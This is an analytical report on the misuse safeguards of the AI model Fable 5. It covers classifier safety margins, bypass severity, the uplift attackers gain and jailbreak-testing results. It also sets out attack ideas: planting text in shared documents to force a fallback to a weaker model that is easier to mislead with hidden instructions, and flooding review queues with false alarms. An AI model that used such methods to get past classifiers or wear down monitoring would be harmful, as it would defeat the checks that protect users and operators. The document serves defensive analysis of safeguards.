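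Anthropic sorts bypasses by severity. A minor bypass only gets through requests that fall inside the safety margin or just beyond it, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. The margin gives little protection against a universal bypass, because the classifier then misses even requests far beyond the margin.

For cybersecurity, the company has published roughly where it draws its lines:

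| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
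| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some false positives |

Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained seems to belong in the third row, and the exploit demonstration in the second.

A wide margin makes the number of reported bypasses a misleading measure of safety. The more harmless requests a classifier is meant to block, the more ways there are to bypass it and get a harmless answer. If an operator widened the margin, testers might well report more bypasses even though the model had become safer. A government that ordered a shutdown after any bypass would give companies a reason to narrow their margins.

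### What attackers can add from elsewhere

Attackers can take whatever a degraded mode still offers and use other models, ordinary software or their own skills for the rest. An operator therefore has to estimate r by asking how much its product adds to what people can already do.

Suppose an attack needs two steps, and Fable 5 in full would give an attacker a 90 percent chance of success at each. In the degraded mode it helps only with step A, because step B looks dangerous. The value of r then depends on which step other tools can already do well:

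| Other tools' success rate | Whole attack, other tools only | With Fable 5 degraded | With Fable 5 in full | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% at A, 10% at B | 9% | 9% | 81% | 0 |
| 10% at A, 90% at B | 9% | 81% | 81% | 1 |

The operator applies the same restriction in both rows. In the first, it withholds the step that attackers can't get elsewhere, which prevents all the harm that Fable 5 would have added. In the second, it withholds a step that they can easily get elsewhere, which prevents none of that harm. Testing Fable 5 alone would show that it refuses step B, but not whether the refusal prevents any harm.

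Anthropic applies this reasoning when it decides what to block. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. It is more willing to let Fable 5 find the rest, because defenders need to find and repair them too. Anthropic will therefore have to change what it blocks as other models improve.

The safeguards on other companies' models matter as well as the models' abilities. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, describes a test of how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers got past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but failed with Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If Grok or Gemini can do the task, an attacker has little reason to spend weeks trying to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

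Companies can also use this comparison to excuse too much. If three companies release models with the same weakness, each can point to the other two and show that its own release adds almost no risk, even though together they have made a new kind of attack easy. It is fairer to compare each release with what was available before any of the three.

Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that the government's reversal showed how hard it was to keep restricting one company while others offered comparable capabilities. That difficulty may have contributed to the reversal, but the government lifted the controls only after Anthropic had added safeguards, so it is weak evidence for Cody's explanation.

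### Forcing a degraded mode on somebody else

An attacker may also want to put another person's system into its degraded mode. Web encryption had this problem in 2014. Before a browser and a website exchange private data, they agree on a version of the encryption protocol. Some old servers failed when a browser offered a recent version, so browsers retried with older ones, going back if necessary to SSL 3.0, from 1996.

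The browser couldn't tell whether a connection had failed because the server was old or because somebody was deliberately interrupting it. In October 2014, Bodo Möller, Thai Duong and Krzysztof Kotowicz of Google described POODLE, an attack that exploited this. An attacker who controlled part of the network could force a modern browser and server back to SSL 3.0, then use a flaw in that version to recover small pieces of private data, such as the cookie that keeps a user logged in.

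Engineers fixed the fallback in two ways. Browsers began adding a signal whenever they retried with an older protocol version, so a server that supported a newer version could refuse the retry as unnecessary. Old servers ignored the signal and worked as before. Browser makers also removed SSL 3.0, so attackers could no longer force people onto it.

Outsiders can also trigger Fable 5's fallback. Because its classifiers also check files, a passage in a shared document that triggers them could switch everyone who opens it in Claude to an Opus model. Usually these users would only get somewhat worse answers. But if the weaker model were also easier to mislead, an attacker could use the switch to have it read instructions hidden in the rest of the document. Operators should therefore test a fallback model against hidden instructions at least as thoroughly as the main one.

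Attackers could exploit account restrictions in a similar way. Someone who steals one employee's login could use it to trigger flags, and if the company doesn't use user identifiers, everyone there might lose access to OpenAI's API.

False alarms can also wear down the people who respond to them. If a burglar sets off a shop's alarm every night for a week, the owner may switch it off. An attacker could likewise send a flood of harmless requests that look dangerous, to fill a review queue or persuade an operator that its classifier is too sensitive.

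A partial remedy, suggested by the web repair, is to check whether the fallback is necessary. If the flagged text came from a file, an operator could remove the file from the conversation and let the stronger model continue. The operator should not ignore flags on files, because an attacker would then put the forbidden request in a file.

The same problem arises with government orders. If one narrow bypass is enough to remove a model from the market, anyone who finds one can take the model away from all its users, and a competitor might want to. Amazon had no obvious competitive motive, since it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases.

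### Making attacks slow and expensive

Since Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every bypass, it tries to make the serious ones hard for attackers to find, and to detect them quickly. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cyber safeguards. Its testers, the US and UK governments and private companies then spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none found a universal bypass.

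Hours of testing are hard to interpret without knowing who did the testing and how. According to CNAS, testers in January 2026 failed to find a universal bypass of Anthropic's defences in over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. By April, the UK's AI Security Institute had found one for GPT-5.5 in six hours. CNAS also reports that the institute developed a bypass of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. CNAS does not say how many kinds of request this bypass unlocked. Since its return, Fable 5 has had a programme for outside researchers to report bypasses.

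Keeping records helps Anthropic investigate a bypass after somebody has used it. The company requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, which it admits harms its relations with customers. A hospital or law firm, for example, may have promised to leave no copies with a supplier. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an alternative for large customers. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This removes much of the privacy objection, but if somebody later reports a new technique, investigators can't search past conversations for it because nobody kept them.

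Monitoring matters because serious attackers run long, large operations, which leave many more traces than a single clever prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe a campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code to attempt intrusions at about thirty organisations. By September 2026 Anthropic had found criminal groups and hacktivists running similar campaigns.

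Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, but this does little against bypasses like the one in June because it exempts cybersecurity requests stopped before any output. The wide margin used to block cybersecurity requests weakens this defence, because a company can't reasonably charge people for requests it expects to block by mistake.

### A scale for grading bypasses

In June the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to say how bad a bypass was. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. Four scores determine the level:

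- Capability gain is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill somebody who knows the technique needs to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass gets CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. Reviewers may not lower that level, but they may raise it, for instance if the bypass has no quick fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

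Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass had a capability gain of zero or close to it. If officials were right that it opened the full abilities of Mythos, the gain would be near the maximum. The scale could not have settled that disagreement, but it would have focused both sides on whether other available models can do the same things, which testers can check.

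A drawback of stopping at zero is that a public, easy and broad technique may gain an attacker nothing on today's model but a great deal on the next one. An operator should keep such techniques on file and rescore them before each release.

CNAS proposed a different set of four measures: how many kinds of request a bypass works for, whether it works in long agent tasks as well as single exchanges, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can reproduce it. It matched these measures to increasingly severe government responses: fixing the bypass, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to users with a verified identity, and ending public access. In June the administration demanded either a fix or an end to public access, then issued an export order within hours.

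Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, followed in November with its own system for rating jailbreaks. The system also considers capability gain, scope and ease of use, and is styled after the scores that security teams give to software vulnerabilities.

### Holding new models back

In November 2026 Anthropic decided against a degraded mode for its next public models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which did not yet meet the standard he believed more capable models require. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*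 (2026) also reports the pause.

Anthropic separately delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains that the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted it. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

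Anthropic had chosen to release Fable 5 with a wide safety margin rather than delay it. The expected-loss comparison shows how a more capable model can reverse that choice. In the original example, with H at 1,000, d at 0.2 and r at 0.1, the degraded mode was best when the chance of harm was between about 1 in 4,500 and 1 in 126. Suppose the new model could do ten times as much damage and its classifiers let through three times the share of that damage. The range would then be about 1 in 35,000 to 1 in 3,750. For a case with a 1 in 2,000 chance of harm, the best choice would change from the degraded mode to blocking.

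Users also lose less from a hold than from a shutdown. They still have the current models, so B is only the improvement the new model would have brought. Nobody has built a product on an unreleased model, whereas the June order interrupted people in the middle of their work.

The hold makes defenders wait for a better tool, and it will prevent much less harm if another company releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Meanwhile, Anthropic can keep learning about its models. It has limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthens monitoring, and has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access similar to an employee's.

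The exit condition is better classifiers, but the passage CyberScoop quotes gives no miss rate or other figure to define "good enough". Without one, outsiders will struggle to tell whether Anthropic resumed releases because its classifiers had improved or because a competitor had moved ahead.
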